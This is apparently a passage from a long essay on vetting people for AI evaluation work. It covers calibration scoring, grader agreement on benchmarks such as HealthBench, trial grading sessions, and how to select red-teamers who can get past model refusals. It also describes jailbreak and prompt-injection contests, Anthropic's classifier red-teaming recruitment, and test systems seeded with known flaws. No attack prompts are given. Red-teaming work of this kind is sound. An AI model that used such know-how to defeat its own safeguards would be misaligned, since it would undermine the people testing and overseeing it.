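Calibration is the match between how sure people say they are and how often they are right. It matters in evaluation work because the people who decide on a model's release often receive verdicts worded with phrases such as "highly likely". For yes-or-no verdicts, the organisation can ask for confidence as a percentage each time and check whether about 80% of the verdicts given with 80% confidence are correct.

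The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a more elaborate method for quantities, called the classical model. The organisation asks questions whose answers it knows but the candidate probably doesn't, such as the results of past experiments. Unlike in an ordinary knowledge test, candidates can do well by describing their uncertainty accurately. For each question, they give three values that they think the true figure has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

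Suppose the question is how accurately novices with only the internet answered a set of difficult biology questions. A candidate might say 3%, 12% and 30%. The three values create four intervals: below 3%, from 3% to 12%, from 12% to 30%, and above 30%. If the true figure is about 5%, it falls into the second interval. Over many questions, a well-calibrated person should find 5% of the true figures in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle ones and 5% in the highest. The mismatch between these expected shares and what actually happened is

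2*N* × Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

where *N* is the number of questions, *s*ᵢ the share of true figures in interval *i*, and *p*ᵢ the expected share. An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. Comparing the result with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom gives *p*, roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least this badly through bad luck. In the classical model, this is the calibration score. For ten questions, some possible results are:

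| True figures in the four intervals | Mismatch | *p* | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 | Good calibration |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 | Perhaps too cautious, but ten questions can't show it |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6.2 | 0.10 | Possible overconfidence |
| 1, 8, 1, 0 | 7.6 | 0.06 | Estimates that are usually too high |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 | Overconfidence |

The person in the last row was 90% sure of ranges that contained the truth only four times out of ten.

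An expert can avoid looking overconfident by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so the classical model also scores how narrow the ranges are. It multiplies the two scores to set each expert's weight in the panel's combined estimate. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, checked the method on 49 studies to see whether some experts really are better than others. They shuffled experts' answers at random to create artificial panels, which should look much like the real ones if the differences between experts were only luck. Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke (2021) considered calibration without the narrowness of the ranges and reported "strong support" for weighting experts by performance.

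This is encouraging for vetting, because a short test is useful only if the differences it finds persist. But Cooke invented the method and is an author of both papers, so independent confirmation would be more convincing. The weights can also look better than they are if researchers set and test them on the same questions, so Cooke and colleagues also report results for questions not used to set the weights. Even a fair test of this kind shows only that weighting improves a panel's combined estimates of quantities. It doesn't show that a low score justifies rejecting someone, or that an expert who estimates quantities well will also grade essays well.

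The weights can also be very sensitive to a few answers. In the table, moving two true figures from the middle intervals to the outer ones lowers *p* from 0.83 to 0.10, and moving two more lowers it to 0.002. Before the adjustment for narrowness, the expert in the first row would get more than 400 times as much weight as the one in the last. Ten questions are too few to justify such a difference, and with so few, the chi-squared distribution is only a rough approximation.

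For vetting, a simpler rule and more questions may be better. Suppose the organisation accepts anyone whose 90% ranges miss the true answer at most twice in ten questions. This rule passes 93% of perfectly calibrated candidates, but also 38% of those whose 90% ranges contain the true answer only 70% of the time. With 20 questions and at most four misses, the figures are 96% and 24%. It also seems sensible to tell candidates their results and test them again, since someone who has never had this kind of feedback may improve quickly.

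### Agreement

If several experts judge the same cases independently, the organisation can compare their verdicts. Stemler (2004) warns against treating agreement as a single thing in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*. Rank correlations, for instance, don't measure whether one expert is stricter than another.

The percentage of matching verdicts is especially misleading when one verdict is rare. Suppose two experts check 100 outputs for dangerous content. Both flag the same 2 outputs, each flags 4 that the other passes, and both pass the remaining 90. They agree on 92%, which sounds excellent. But each of them flags 6% and passes 94%, so they would agree on 0.06² + 0.94², or 88.7%, if they flagged outputs at random at those rates. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore

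(0.920 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) ≈ 0.29

If each expert had flagged half of the outputs and they had still agreed on 92%, kappa would have been 0.84. In the first case, ten outputs were flagged by at least one expert, and the experts agreed on only two of them. For an evaluation of dangerous capabilities, these ten matter far more than the 90 harmless ones. A vetting exercise should therefore contain many more borderline and dangerous-looking outputs than the real work does. When Goldfarb and colleagues measured agreement between experts, they similarly included extra examples from rare categories.

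The largest body of evidence on agreement between experts who grade AI models comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice. Physicians decided whether a model's response met a written criterion, such as asking for information it needed. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these verdicts, given by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, and found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Since 77% of all verdicts were "met", two physicians who chose "met" at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a kappa of 0.36, which is approximate because a few cases had more than two graders. HealthBench's developers reported 55% to 75% agreement between physicians. This may be lower than the 77.5% of cases without disagreement because their measure gives extra weight to the rarer verdict.

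Most of the variation in the physicians' verdicts (81.8%) depended on the particular case. The criterion they were applying accounted for 15.8%, and differences in how strict they were accounted for only 2.4%. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the verdicts of seven physicians whose strictness was unusual, the rate of disagreement fell by 0.06 percentage points, so vetting graders for average strictness would have achieved almost nothing here. Physicians also showed no sign of disagreeing less within their own specialty, but this is weak evidence because Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that person graded.

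No physician graded the same case twice, so the 22.5% disagreement rate is hard to interpret. By the formula for reversals, two physicians who held identical views but each slipped at random on 13% of cases would also disagree about 22.5% of the time. The disagreement could in principle come entirely from differences of opinion, entirely from careless errors, or from any mixture of the two. Having physicians grade even a few hundred cases a second time would have helped to separate them, which is a strong reason to include repeats in vetting.

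Agreement isn't much better in other professions. GDPval's graders agreed 71% of the time, which would be a kappa of 0.42 if there were only two possible verdicts and both were equally common. An organisation that requires a candidate to match a single experienced grader 90% of the time is therefore asking for more agreement than experienced graders seem to reach with each other.

### Error and legitimate disagreement

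When a candidate disagrees with the panel, the organisation has to work out why, because rejecting everyone who disagrees would leave it with graders who share the same blind spots.

One common reason experts disagree is that the case leaves something out and each expert fills the gap differently. A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the HealthBench conversations by type of uncertainty. When a conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases. When the only uncertainty was in medicine itself, they disagreed on 13.4%, close to the 13.2% for cases with no uncertainty. Doctors can apparently agree that a question is open, but they have more trouble agreeing when one imagines a healthy 30-year-old and the other a frail 80-year-old. Still, these labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so better-written cases wouldn't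 remove most of it.

Experts sometimes see the same facts but want different things. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 responses from four AI models to invented messages about mental health. After spending 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising together, the psychiatrists rated each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and the severity of potential harm, without knowing which model had written it.

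The three psychiatrists agreed very little. Their intraclass correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 for the eight qualities, and values below 0.40 usually count as poor. This measure is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the overall figure from 0.27 to 0.53. On average, their ratings diverged more for responses about hallucinations and suicide, which are among the cases where a mistake could do most harm, than for those about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

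The clearest disagreement was over whether a response conveyed the AI's limits. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2 and explained in an interview that she gave high marks only if the response included an explicit reminder that the model was an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough if the response wasn't presented as therapy and included a suggestion to seek professional help. Of the 170 responses he gave a 4, she gave 163 a 2.

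Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists had coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, which averaging can't reconcile. The evidence is strong for this quality, because the explanation fits the ratings almost perfectly, but weaker for the others. The interviews took place after the ratings, and Kahneman and Klein caution that people can't be relied on to explain accurately why they made a decision. Three psychiatrists chosen for their different outlooks also can't show how much psychiatrists in general disagree. And some of the conflict looks easier to resolve than the researchers suggest. A developer can decide whether its product must remind users that it is an AI, then tell the graders, who can apply the rule even if they still dislike it.

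Agreement can be much higher when the question is narrower. Goldfarb and colleagues at Forum AI, which builds automated graders that imitate experts, measured agreement between two experts who hadn't helped to write the company's standards. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the two scored 0.83 when sorting the sources in AI-generated news answers into six types, such as scholarly or commercial. They scored 0.72 on whether an answer was politically neutral and 0.65 on which way a biased answer leaned. The three psychiatrists scored between −0.20 and 0.21 on the same scale. Some of this gap must come from the questions, since it is easier to recognise a scholarly article than to rate empathy, and from Forum AI's work rewriting unclear standards.

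The organisation can often tell what kind of disagreement it has by going back to the candidate. If it points out a sentence the candidate overlooked and the verdict changes, the candidate had made an error. If two experts agree once they know the patient's age, the case was incomplete. If the candidate has taken everything into account, applies the same principle to similar cases, and other competent people find the principle defensible, the disagreement is legitimate. Goldfarb and colleagues call this "reasonable pluralism". They refer such cases to a larger group and, if that group can't agree either, take a majority vote. They acknowledge that choosing a single label hides information, and plan to record the ambiguity in future. For a safety evaluation, it seems better to record it from the start, since "two of five psychiatrists thought this reply was dangerous" is more useful than "safe".

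A candidate with an unusual but well-argued view is therefore worth keeping, provided they can apply a standard they disagree with. The organisation can easily test this by explaining its rule after the first round and repeating a few of the disputed cases. Someone who still grades by their own rule may be an excellent adviser on what the standard should be, but shouldn't be a grader.

### A paid trial session

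These checks work best in a paid trial session, where the candidate does the actual job for a few hours. Goldfarb and colleagues describe something close to this, designed to test "evaluative judgment", the ability to reason under uncertainty, separate evidence from interpretation, and notice when an adequate-looking answer relies on an unstated assumption. Every candidate works through some cases that the company has already scored and others that are ambiguous. They are assessed on how thorough and disciplined their reasoning is, not on whether their answers match the company's. Goldfarb and colleagues also favour people whose conclusions are regularly challenged at work, such as investigators. This is plausible and fits the evidence on feedback, but they don't compare the people they selected with those they rejected, so we don't know how well the exercises work.

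The session should have the same time limit, interface, instructions and volume as the job. Volume is easy to neglect. Each of the three psychiatrists had to give 2,880 ratings, which would take 16 hours at 20 seconds each, and someone who judges ten responses well may be answering with little thought by the two-hundredth. The time limit matters because a candidate who needs half an hour to reach a sound verdict will have to rush if the job allows four minutes.

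A four-hour session could contain 60 outputs, at four minutes each:

- **Thirty ordinary outputs**, some with known answers of the kind used in the entry test, to check that the candidate's knowledge holds up at this speed.
- **Ten outputs that appear twice**, once in the first hour and once in the last. Reversals reveal inconsistency, and if the later verdicts are mostly more lenient, the candidate may be getting tired.
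- **Ten ambiguous outputs** that have divided experienced graders. For some of them, the best response is to say what information is missing.

The candidate gives a confidence level with every verdict. At $60 an hour, the session costs $240 per person, or $6,000 for the 25 or so people left after the knowledge test.

The organisation should first try the session on people who already do the job well. If they disagree about nearly everything, the instructions are probably unclear. Feffer and colleagues have shown how much the wording of a task can influence red teaming. They took the instructions from five real exercises for human red-teamers and rewrote them into 45 versions that named different risks more or less precisely. The same AI attacker used all 45 versions to make 22,500 attacks on five models, and another AI model judged whether each attack had succeeded.

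| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Names only a broad area of risk | 18.3% |
| Names a narrower area | 16.1% |
| Names one specific harm | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The main patterns also appeared when Feffer and colleagues used a stronger model as the attacker. On average, the choice of risk area changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, almost as much as the choice of model under attack, which changed them by a factor of 1.31. However, the researchers controlled only the risk and how precisely the instructions named it. Whether the instructions had examples or definitions depended on which of the five exercises they came from, so another feature of those exercises could explain the difference.

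The attackers were also AI agents, and people may react differently, since a person can ask what an instruction means or ignore it. But people are probably affected to some degree, and even the possibility should change how an organisation interprets a trial. If one candidate finds eight failures with instructions that include examples, and another finds five without them, the organisation can't conclude that the first is better. All candidates should get the same wording, ideally the wording they will work with later. The time allowed in real exercises varied from thirty minutes to two weeks, so results from one exercise may not predict much about how somebody would do in another.

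At the end of the session, the candidate defends two verdicts in writing, under supervision so that a chatbot can't do it for them. The organisation picks one verdict on an ambiguous case and one where the candidate was very confident but most experienced graders disagreed. It can ask what in the output led to the verdict, what the best argument for the opposite verdict is, and which missing fact would change the candidate's mind. Another question adapts Klein's premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and writes down the reasons. The candidate imagines learning a year later that the verdict was wrong, and explains what probably happened.

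"The answer is unsafe because it lacks nuance" is a poor defence, because it would fit almost any output. "I failed it because it tells her to wait until Monday, but I'd pass it if she had already spoken to a doctor today" is much better, because someone else can check it and disagree. Two people should score the defences independently, without giving credit for verdicts they agree with.

The organisation shouldn't put too much weight on eloquence. The neonatal nurses would at first have struggled to defend their correct verdicts in writing, and a fluent candidate can write a good defence of a careless verdict. If the candidate's field provides prompt and clear feedback, a record of being right should count for more than the explanation. Without such feedback, as with replies to people in a crisis, the written defence is one of the few things the organisation can examine, and it should compare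 that defence with the candidate's judgements of the other 58 outputs.

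## Vetting red-teamers for adversarial skill

Someone who is good at judging a model's answers may still be unable to get past its refusals. Red-teamers therefore need a separate test of whether they can make a safeguard fail.

### Why experts and attackers fail in different ways

Domain experts mostly ask clear questions of colleagues who want to help. When a model refuses, a virologist may reasonably record the refusal and move on. A skilled attacker uses the refusal to guess what triggers the safeguard, tests the guess, and may repeat this for days. Scientific training doesn't teach this, which is why Anthropic had to show its biosecurity experts how to get around refusals.

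Red-teamers who are skilled at attacking models may get a long, confident answer without knowing whether it is correct, whether it is already in textbooks, or whether it still answers the dangerous question they started with. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) recommends that technical staff look for a model's weaknesses and domain specialists judge the real-world impact. It also cites research suggesting that most employees who do red teaming know little about law, ethics, history or culture. The paper bases its recommendation on experience in computer security and doesn't compare different kinds of team.

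The amount of attacking skill a red-teamer needs depends on the safeguard. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) describes 45-minute sessions with 20 people recruited because stereotypes target them, not for their skill at attacking models. They made a total of 82 attempts to get harmful output, of which the researchers counted 52 as successful, 14 as ambiguous and 16 as failures. Personal experience was often enough against that model. A virologist will probably do much worse against a safeguard built to stop determined attackers.

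### One person, a pair, or grading afterwards

The simplest arrangement is to hire one person with both domain expertise and adversarial skill, which has the same advantages as using a single expert instead of a panel. But in a hypothetical specialty with 40 practitioners, where one in ten can attack a model well, there are only four candidates, and some will be busy. Someone who works alone also grades their own findings, which creates a conflict of interest if they earn a bonus for each one.

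Pairing an attacker with a domain expert makes hiring easier. The expert can point out that an ordinary-looking answer reveals the hard part, or that the attacker has spent an hour extracting information that is already in a textbook. But pairing uses a lot of expert time. If ten attackers work for 40 hours each, always with an expert beside them, the organisation needs 400 expert hours. If the attackers work alone and submit 300 outputs, experts who spend ten minutes on each can grade them in 50 hours.

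Having experts grade outputs after the attack is cheaper than having them work alongside the attackers, but nobody corrects an attacker who is pursuing something harmless, and attackers may throw away outputs whose importance they don't recognise. As a compromise, an expert can choose the target questions and define what counts as a dangerous answer before the attack begins, then answer the attackers' questions at set times. A second expert, who doesn't know how hard each output was to get, then grades the outputs.

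European banks already divide the work in a similar way. Under TIBER-EU, a framework for simulated attacks on financial firms, one team studies who might attack the firm and writes realistic scenarios, and a separate team of testers carries them out. The two teams work together throughout, but the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025) bars the testers from unduly influencing the first team's report before the handover. A similar rule for AI would stop red-teamers from choosing targets they already know how to hit.

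### What each selection route proves

Organisations can find red-teamers through their past findings, public competitions, bug bounties (schemes that pay outsiders to report security flaws), certificates or open applications. The table summarises what each route can show about a candidate.

| Route | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Past findings | The candidate or their team once broke a real system | Who did what, and whether they could do it again |
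| Public competition | Success against set targets under known rules | How much came from skill and how much from time |
| Bug-bounty reputation | Companies have accepted the candidate's reports | Whether the flaws were serious or hard to find |
| Practical certificate | The candidate completed set tasks in an exam | Whether the skill extends to AI models |
| Open application | The candidate can describe relevant experience | Whether the description is true |

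A candidate's past findings are the most direct evidence of adversarial skill, if the candidate can explain them. The organisation should choose a flaw that the developer has already fixed and ask what the candidate expected, which ideas failed, and how they knew the result was real. The affected company can often confirm who reported the flaw. Offering details of an unfixed flaw to impress the interviewer is a good reason not to hire a candidate, even if it shows some skill.

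**Competitions** are easy to enter, so taking part is little evidence of skill. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded, about 3.4% of the total and an average of about 31 per participant. Participants repeatedly broke all 22 models on every type of forbidden behaviour, so even a success in such a contest may not show unusual skill.

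A high place on the leaderboard is better evidence, but it can also reflect persistence. In the competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), participants could take a strategy that had worked on one model and adapt it for others, so a single good idea could produce many successes. Successes also rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest. Before relying on a ranking, an organisation should ask how many attempts the candidate made and how many different ideas produced the successes.

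Contests with tasks of increasing difficulty separate people better. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses a ten-day contest run by HackerOne, a bug-bounty company, and Hack The Box, which trains security specialists. About 98% of the 217 active players solved the introductory challenge, but only about 34% solved the last one, which had several layers of defence. Solving the first challenge is therefore almost no evidence of skill, while solving the last puts a candidate in roughly the top third. Failing to solve the last challenge is weaker evidence, because some players may have run out of time or interest.

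**Bug-bounty reputation** is useful evidence because it is based on reports that companies accepted. But a programme usually pays only the first person to report a flaw, and *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) puts duplicates at 30–40% of submissions. Someone can spend weeks on a difficult flaw and earn nothing because a rival reported it first. This encourages people to rush to new programmes, where payouts are higher and bugs are easier to find, so a long list of rewards may mostly reflect speed and a good choice of programmes.

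Bounty payments aren't a reliable measure of difficulty either. *Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs* (2017) cites a study of 703 flaws in 24 products that found only a weak correlation between a flaw's severity and its payout. The paper also finds that contributors who concentrate on particular projects differ in activity and motivation from those who move between projects. For a long campaign against one safeguard, it seems sensible to prefer someone who has kept testing a product after its easy flaws had been found.

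Certificates vary so much that the ECB doesn't recommend any by name. It suggests checking whether candidates had to do technical tasks in a laboratory or only answer multiple-choice questions, whether anyone supervised the exam, and whether the certificate expires. The requirements for a certificate may also have changed since the candidate earned it. The answers to some exams are easy to find online.

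The best-known exam from OffSec, a security training company, tests practical skill well, because candidates spend almost a day breaking into machines under supervision and then write a report. CREST, an industry body, certifies individuals and accredits companies, so the organisation should check which one a CV refers to. Someone can hold a traditional certificate from either without having attacked a language model. Newer exams in AI red teaming are closer to the job but may become outdated quickly, because developers fix the weaknesses that candidates learned to exploit. It is worth asking what kind of system the candidate had to attack, and when.

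**Open applications** can reach people whom the other routes miss, but the organisation has to ask for the right skill on the form. OpenAI's 2023 call for its Red Teaming Network listed technical ability as "not required". That made sense for recruiting domain experts, but an organisation couldn't assume that people admitted this way knew how to attack a safeguard.

### Anthropic's scored applications

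*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic recruited outsiders to attack one of its safeguards. The company received 800 applications and invited 405 people, all but six of them applicants. It looked for available time, red-teaming experience and ethical judgement. Applicants described their jailbreaking experience and answered open-ended questions, and Anthropic used its Claude 3 Opus model to score the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics. It invited the applicants with the highest scores.

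About half of the applicants received an invitation, so the scoring removed only the weaker half. The group included professors, experienced red-teaming contractors and motivated newcomers. Applicants classified themselves as new, as part-time or hobbyist, or as full-time bug-bounty hunters. Most of those invited had some jailbreaking experience.

The account of recruitment doesn't report whether people with higher scores went on to find more problems, so it isn't evidence that the scoring worked. The scores may not predict much, because a written answer about attacking a model only describes skill, and an applicant can get a chatbot to write a good one. The ethics score has a similar weakness, since a dishonest applicant usually knows what an honest one would write. The account also doesn't explain how Anthropic combined the three scores. If it added them up, a skilled attacker with a poor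 ethics score could still have got in, which a separate minimum for ethics would have prevented.

Scoring applications with a model is quick and cheap, and it can apply the same standard to the last application as to the first, which a tired recruiter may not. A company could also check fairly easily whether the scores predict results. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 of those invited became active, meaning that they made at least 15 queries and triggered the safeguard at least three times. With that many people, a true correlation of 0.2 between scores and results would be statistically significant about three times in four. Low scorers never took part, however, and this range restriction could hide some of the relationship. Admitting 30 or 40 randomly chosen low scorers, with access only to a harmless test system, would give a fairer comparison.

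Only 45% of those invited became active. In the contest that Bozdemir and colleagues studied, 43% of those who registered did. An organisation that wants 50 active volunteers would therefore probably need to invite more than 110, although people with a paid contract may be more reliable.

### What banks require of their testers

Finance has much more detailed rules for choosing attackers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), usually called DORA, requires certain financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate a realistic attacker against the firm's working systems. Firms must do this at least every three years, according to EUR-Lex's summary. DORA requires testers to be certified by an accreditation body or to follow a formal code of conduct. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) adds the requirements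 for external testers in the left-hand column below, and TIBER-EU has nearly the same ones. The right-hand column is an assessment of how well each would suit AI red teaming.

| Requirement for external testers | Would it suit AI red teaming? |
|---|---|
| At least five references from earlier tests | Yes for firms, but it would exclude most talented newcomers |
| A manager with five years' experience and two testers with two years each | Poorly, because the field is young and years predict little |
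| Five earlier assignments between them | Better than years, if the assignments were similar |
| Detailed CVs and suitable certificates | Partly, as a reason to look further |
| Knowledge of the business under test | Yes, and in AI a domain expert can supply it |
| Insurance that covers misconduct and negligence | For firms, but hardly for a hobbyist |
| No work for the firm's defenders at the same time | Yes |

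Someone who began red teaming with GPT-4 in August 2022 won't have five years' experience until August 2027, so an AI company that copied the five-year rule for managers would have almost nobody to choose from. Years of experience predict performance badly in other jobs, so the rule wouldn't be a good one even if enough people met it.

Banks are strict about testers' experience partly because the testers attack live systems, where a mistake could interrupt services or corrupt data. This reason often doesn't apply to AI, because an unskilled tester talking to an isolated chatbot mostly wastes time. The case for requiring experience is much stronger if the tester will attack an AI agent that can act on real systems.

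The rules' distinction between penetration testing and red teaming also seems useful for AI. A conventional penetration test often looks for technical faults in a single system, while a red team simulates a whole attack on a firm, including its people and procedures. The Commission wants banks to check that testers can do red teaming, since experience of penetration testing isn't enough. Similarly, someone who is good at getting forbidden text from a chatbot may never have tested an agent with access to email and files.

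In exceptional circumstances, a bank may hire testers who don't meet a requirement in the table if it takes steps to reduce the resulting risk and records them. An AI organisation could make such exceptions routinely, for example by pairing a gifted newcomer with an experienced tester for the first month. The ECB also tells banks not to rely on certificates alone and to talk to the testers about what they know. Its suggested questions include whether they can change an attack when the target behaves unexpectedly, and whether they can provide a sample report.

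The ECB bases its guidance on best practice and experience from numerous earlier tests. That deserves some weight, but it isn't a comparison of teams that met the requirements with teams that didn't, so it doesn't show that a tester with five references is better than one with three.

### Few testers or many

In bug bounties and AI competitions, a few participants find a large share of the flaws. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) measured how many rewards each researcher earned in a bounty programme. Among the more productive researchers, the chance of finding more than *x* flaws was roughly proportional to

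1 / *x*^1.63

Of the people who find more than a given number of flaws, about 32% find more than twice that number and about 2% find more than ten times that number. The pattern stops at around 40 flaws. If it also held for people with only one find, the top tenth of finders would account for roughly a third of all flaws. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports a similarly skewed distribution for its competition and suggests that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. In both cases, some of the difference may come from how many hours people spent.

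When the distribution is skewed, admitting the best testers matters more than how good the average one is. As an invented example, suppose that 5 of 100 applicants could find a serious flaw, and that a useful test passes 80% of those 5 and 20% of the rest.

| How the organisation chooses | People admitted | Strong attackers admitted, on average | Chance of admitting at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
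| The useful test | 23 | 4 | over 99% |
| A test unrelated to the skill | 23 | 1.2 | 74% |
| Lottery for 50 places | 50 | 2.5 | 97% |
| Lottery for 10 places | 10 | 0.5 | 42% |

An organisation with a good test can work with a much smaller group of red-teamers. But if it doesn't know whether its test is good, admitting only a few people is risky, and it would do better to admit many.

The bounty data also support using large groups. The number of flaws found in a programme grew in proportion to the number of researchers raised to the power of 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers found about 2.1 times as many flaws. This doesn't prove that adding people would have that effect, because programmes with more flaws or better pay may attract more researchers. Larger groups also produce more duplicate reports to sort through, and each person given access to a sensitive system adds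 to the risk of a leak.

An organisation can get most of the benefit by admitting many people to a low-risk system and moving those who do well to the sensitive one. It should look at distinct findings per hour as well as the total, because the total favours people with more free time. It should also give people long enough to show what they can do, since successes are rare.

### When a tester finds nothing

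Suppose one tester succeeds on 3% of attempts and another on 1%. The 3% rate is close to the average in the contest with 1.8 million attempts. In 50 attempts, the better tester has a 22% chance of finding nothing and the weaker one has a 61% chance, so one report with no findings isn't enough to tell which tester wrote it.

The difference matters because a strong tester's failure is evidence that a safeguard works, while a weak tester's is nearly worthless. Imagine that an organisation thinks there is a 50% chance that its safeguard has a serious flaw. A strong tester would find the flaw 80% of the time, and a weak one 10% of the time. After an unsuccessful attack, the chance that the flaw exists is

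0.5 × (1 − *d*) / (0.5 × (1 − *d*) + 0.5)

where *d* is the tester's chance of finding it. This gives 17% for the strong tester and 47% for the weak one, so the weak tester's report has barely changed anything.

The organisation can find out which kind of tester it has by first having them attack a system with planted flaws. Software engineers use a similar technique, called error seeding, to estimate how many faults their testing misses. Suppose the system has five independent flaws, each as hard to find as the real one, and the pass mark is three. The strong tester would pass 94% of the time and the weak one less than 1% of the time. If a tester finds four of the planted flaws but nothing in the real system, the organisation has some reason to trust the safeguard. If they find none in either, the tester is probably weak, and the organisation should get someone else to attack the safeguard.

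As in the exercises for domain experts, the material should be harmless. For example, the system could protect an invented password. The flaws can come from old versions of the organisation's own safeguards, which makes them more realistic than flaws invented for the test. Their difficulty should vary, because finding a flaw that 98% of people find shows only that a candidate understands the task, and a flaw that nobody finds can't distinguish between candidates.

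Candidates shouldn't know how many flaws the test system has. Contest players have a reason to keep trying because they know each challenge has a solution, but a tester facing a real safeguard may be looking for a flaw that isn't there. It also helps to include a second system with no known flaws and not tell candidates which is which. Some candidates will claim to have broken the second system, and the organisation can check whether they found a new flaw or are exaggerating.

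If a candidate gets stuck early in a vetting test, the organisation could note where, take them past that point and see how they manage the rest. This idea also comes from finance, where the Commission's rules allow the people who run a bank's test to give testers a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, when they can't advance on their own. Someone who can't get past the first defence but easily breaks the next two may be valuable on a team, even if they would have nothing to report when working alone.

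The main weakness of using a deliberately flawed system as a test is that it contains only flaws the organisation already knows about. A tester who has memorised the usual methods may find all of them and still miss a new kind of flaw, while an original thinker might miss some of them but find the new one. A good result therefore shows that a tester would probably find a familiar kind of weakness if it were there, but is much weaker evidence that the safeguard would withstand an attacker with a new idea. The organisation also has to replace the flaws regularly, as it does the items in a knowledge test.

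## Deciding who can be trusted with access, and what to require of suppliers

A red-teamer who finds a new flaw in a safeguard could sell the details. Tests of knowledge, judgement and attacking skill don't show what candidates will do with what they learn, so the organisation has to assess their interests and habits separately. It also has to limit the damage they could do if it misjudges them.

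### Interests that could bend a verdict

When OpenAI recruited for its Red Teaming Network in 2023, its criteria included "No conflicts of interest". Taken literally, this would exclude almost everyone in a small field. A virologist may own shares in a developer, receive research money from one, or hope to work for one. Research can create conflicts too. A scientist who has argued in print that models can't help novices would be embarrassed by evidence that they can, and someone who has built a benchmark would like people to use it. OpenAI also wanted members who were "passionate about improving AI safety", which is understandable, but such people may expect to find danger.

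It is more practical to ask about particular interests and decide what to do about each. Someone with a job application pending at the developer shouldn't grade its model. The founder of a company that sells laboratory software could still judge virology answers, but not whether the model outperforms that software. If someone has published a strong opinion, recording it and adding a panel member who holds the opposite view may be enough.

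Early access to a model can itself create an interest. A chemist who learns in March that a model due in June can do a certain kind of analysis has three months to start a company, or to abandon a research project the model will make obsolete. Ahmad and colleagues list this among the risks of red teaming and write that it needs addressing, but don't propose a method. A contract can forbid testers to trade shares on what they learn or to use unreleased results in their own products, but they will still know which problems the next model will solve. Giving several competing research groups access at the same time would at least spread the advantage.

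Payment is the hardest conflict to avoid, because the company under evaluation usually pays the evaluator. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind two new laws on AI auditors, raised this problem in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). OpenAI offers its outside assessors money or free use of its models, which some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results. But an assessor who hopes for another contract still has a reason to be lenient.

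AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets a stricter standard. It would bar AI companies from owning or governing the organisations that assess them from the inside, and from having other significant business with those organisations. It wouldn't rule out an evaluator that earns most of its income from evaluating one developer, so it helps to ask what share of an evaluator's revenue comes from each developer.

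Having two roles can create a conflict of interest for a supplier even without extra payment. Goodfire, one of the four groups that will work inside OpenAI, will help to debug models during training. ITPro reports that OpenAI's researchers are the "primary audience" for this work, although Goodfire will also publish its findings. If Goodfire later had to judge the safety of the same models, it would partly be judging its own repairs. European banks can't use testers who are also working for their defenders, and the same rule would make sense here.

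### Dangerous information and disturbing material

Most leaks probably come from well-meaning people rather than spies. A careful scientist may paste a restricted document into a chatbot to summarise it, or describe an interesting result to a colleague at a conference. During the paid trial session, the organisation can give candidates a harmless document marked as restricted, explain the rules for handling it, and check whether they follow those rules while busy with something else. It can also reduce the risk by lending testers a computer that doesn't allow copying, since even an honest expert may have an insecure laptop.

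Whether someone can cope with disturbing material is much harder to assess. Such work can harm testers psychologically, and Ahmad and colleagues add that it can make them less productive. It can also distort the results, because a tester who has had enough after two hours may stop trying, and their report will make the safeguard look stronger than it is.

An interview can't reliably predict how someone will react to weeks of disturbing material, and questions about medical history are intrusive and, in some countries, illegal before a job offer. Candidates who have worked as content moderators or in child protection know what to expect, but that work may also have harmed them. It seems better to show candidates a mild example and let them choose which subjects they will work on. They should be able to stop at any time without losing pay for the session, because otherwise the people who most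 need the money will carry on longest.

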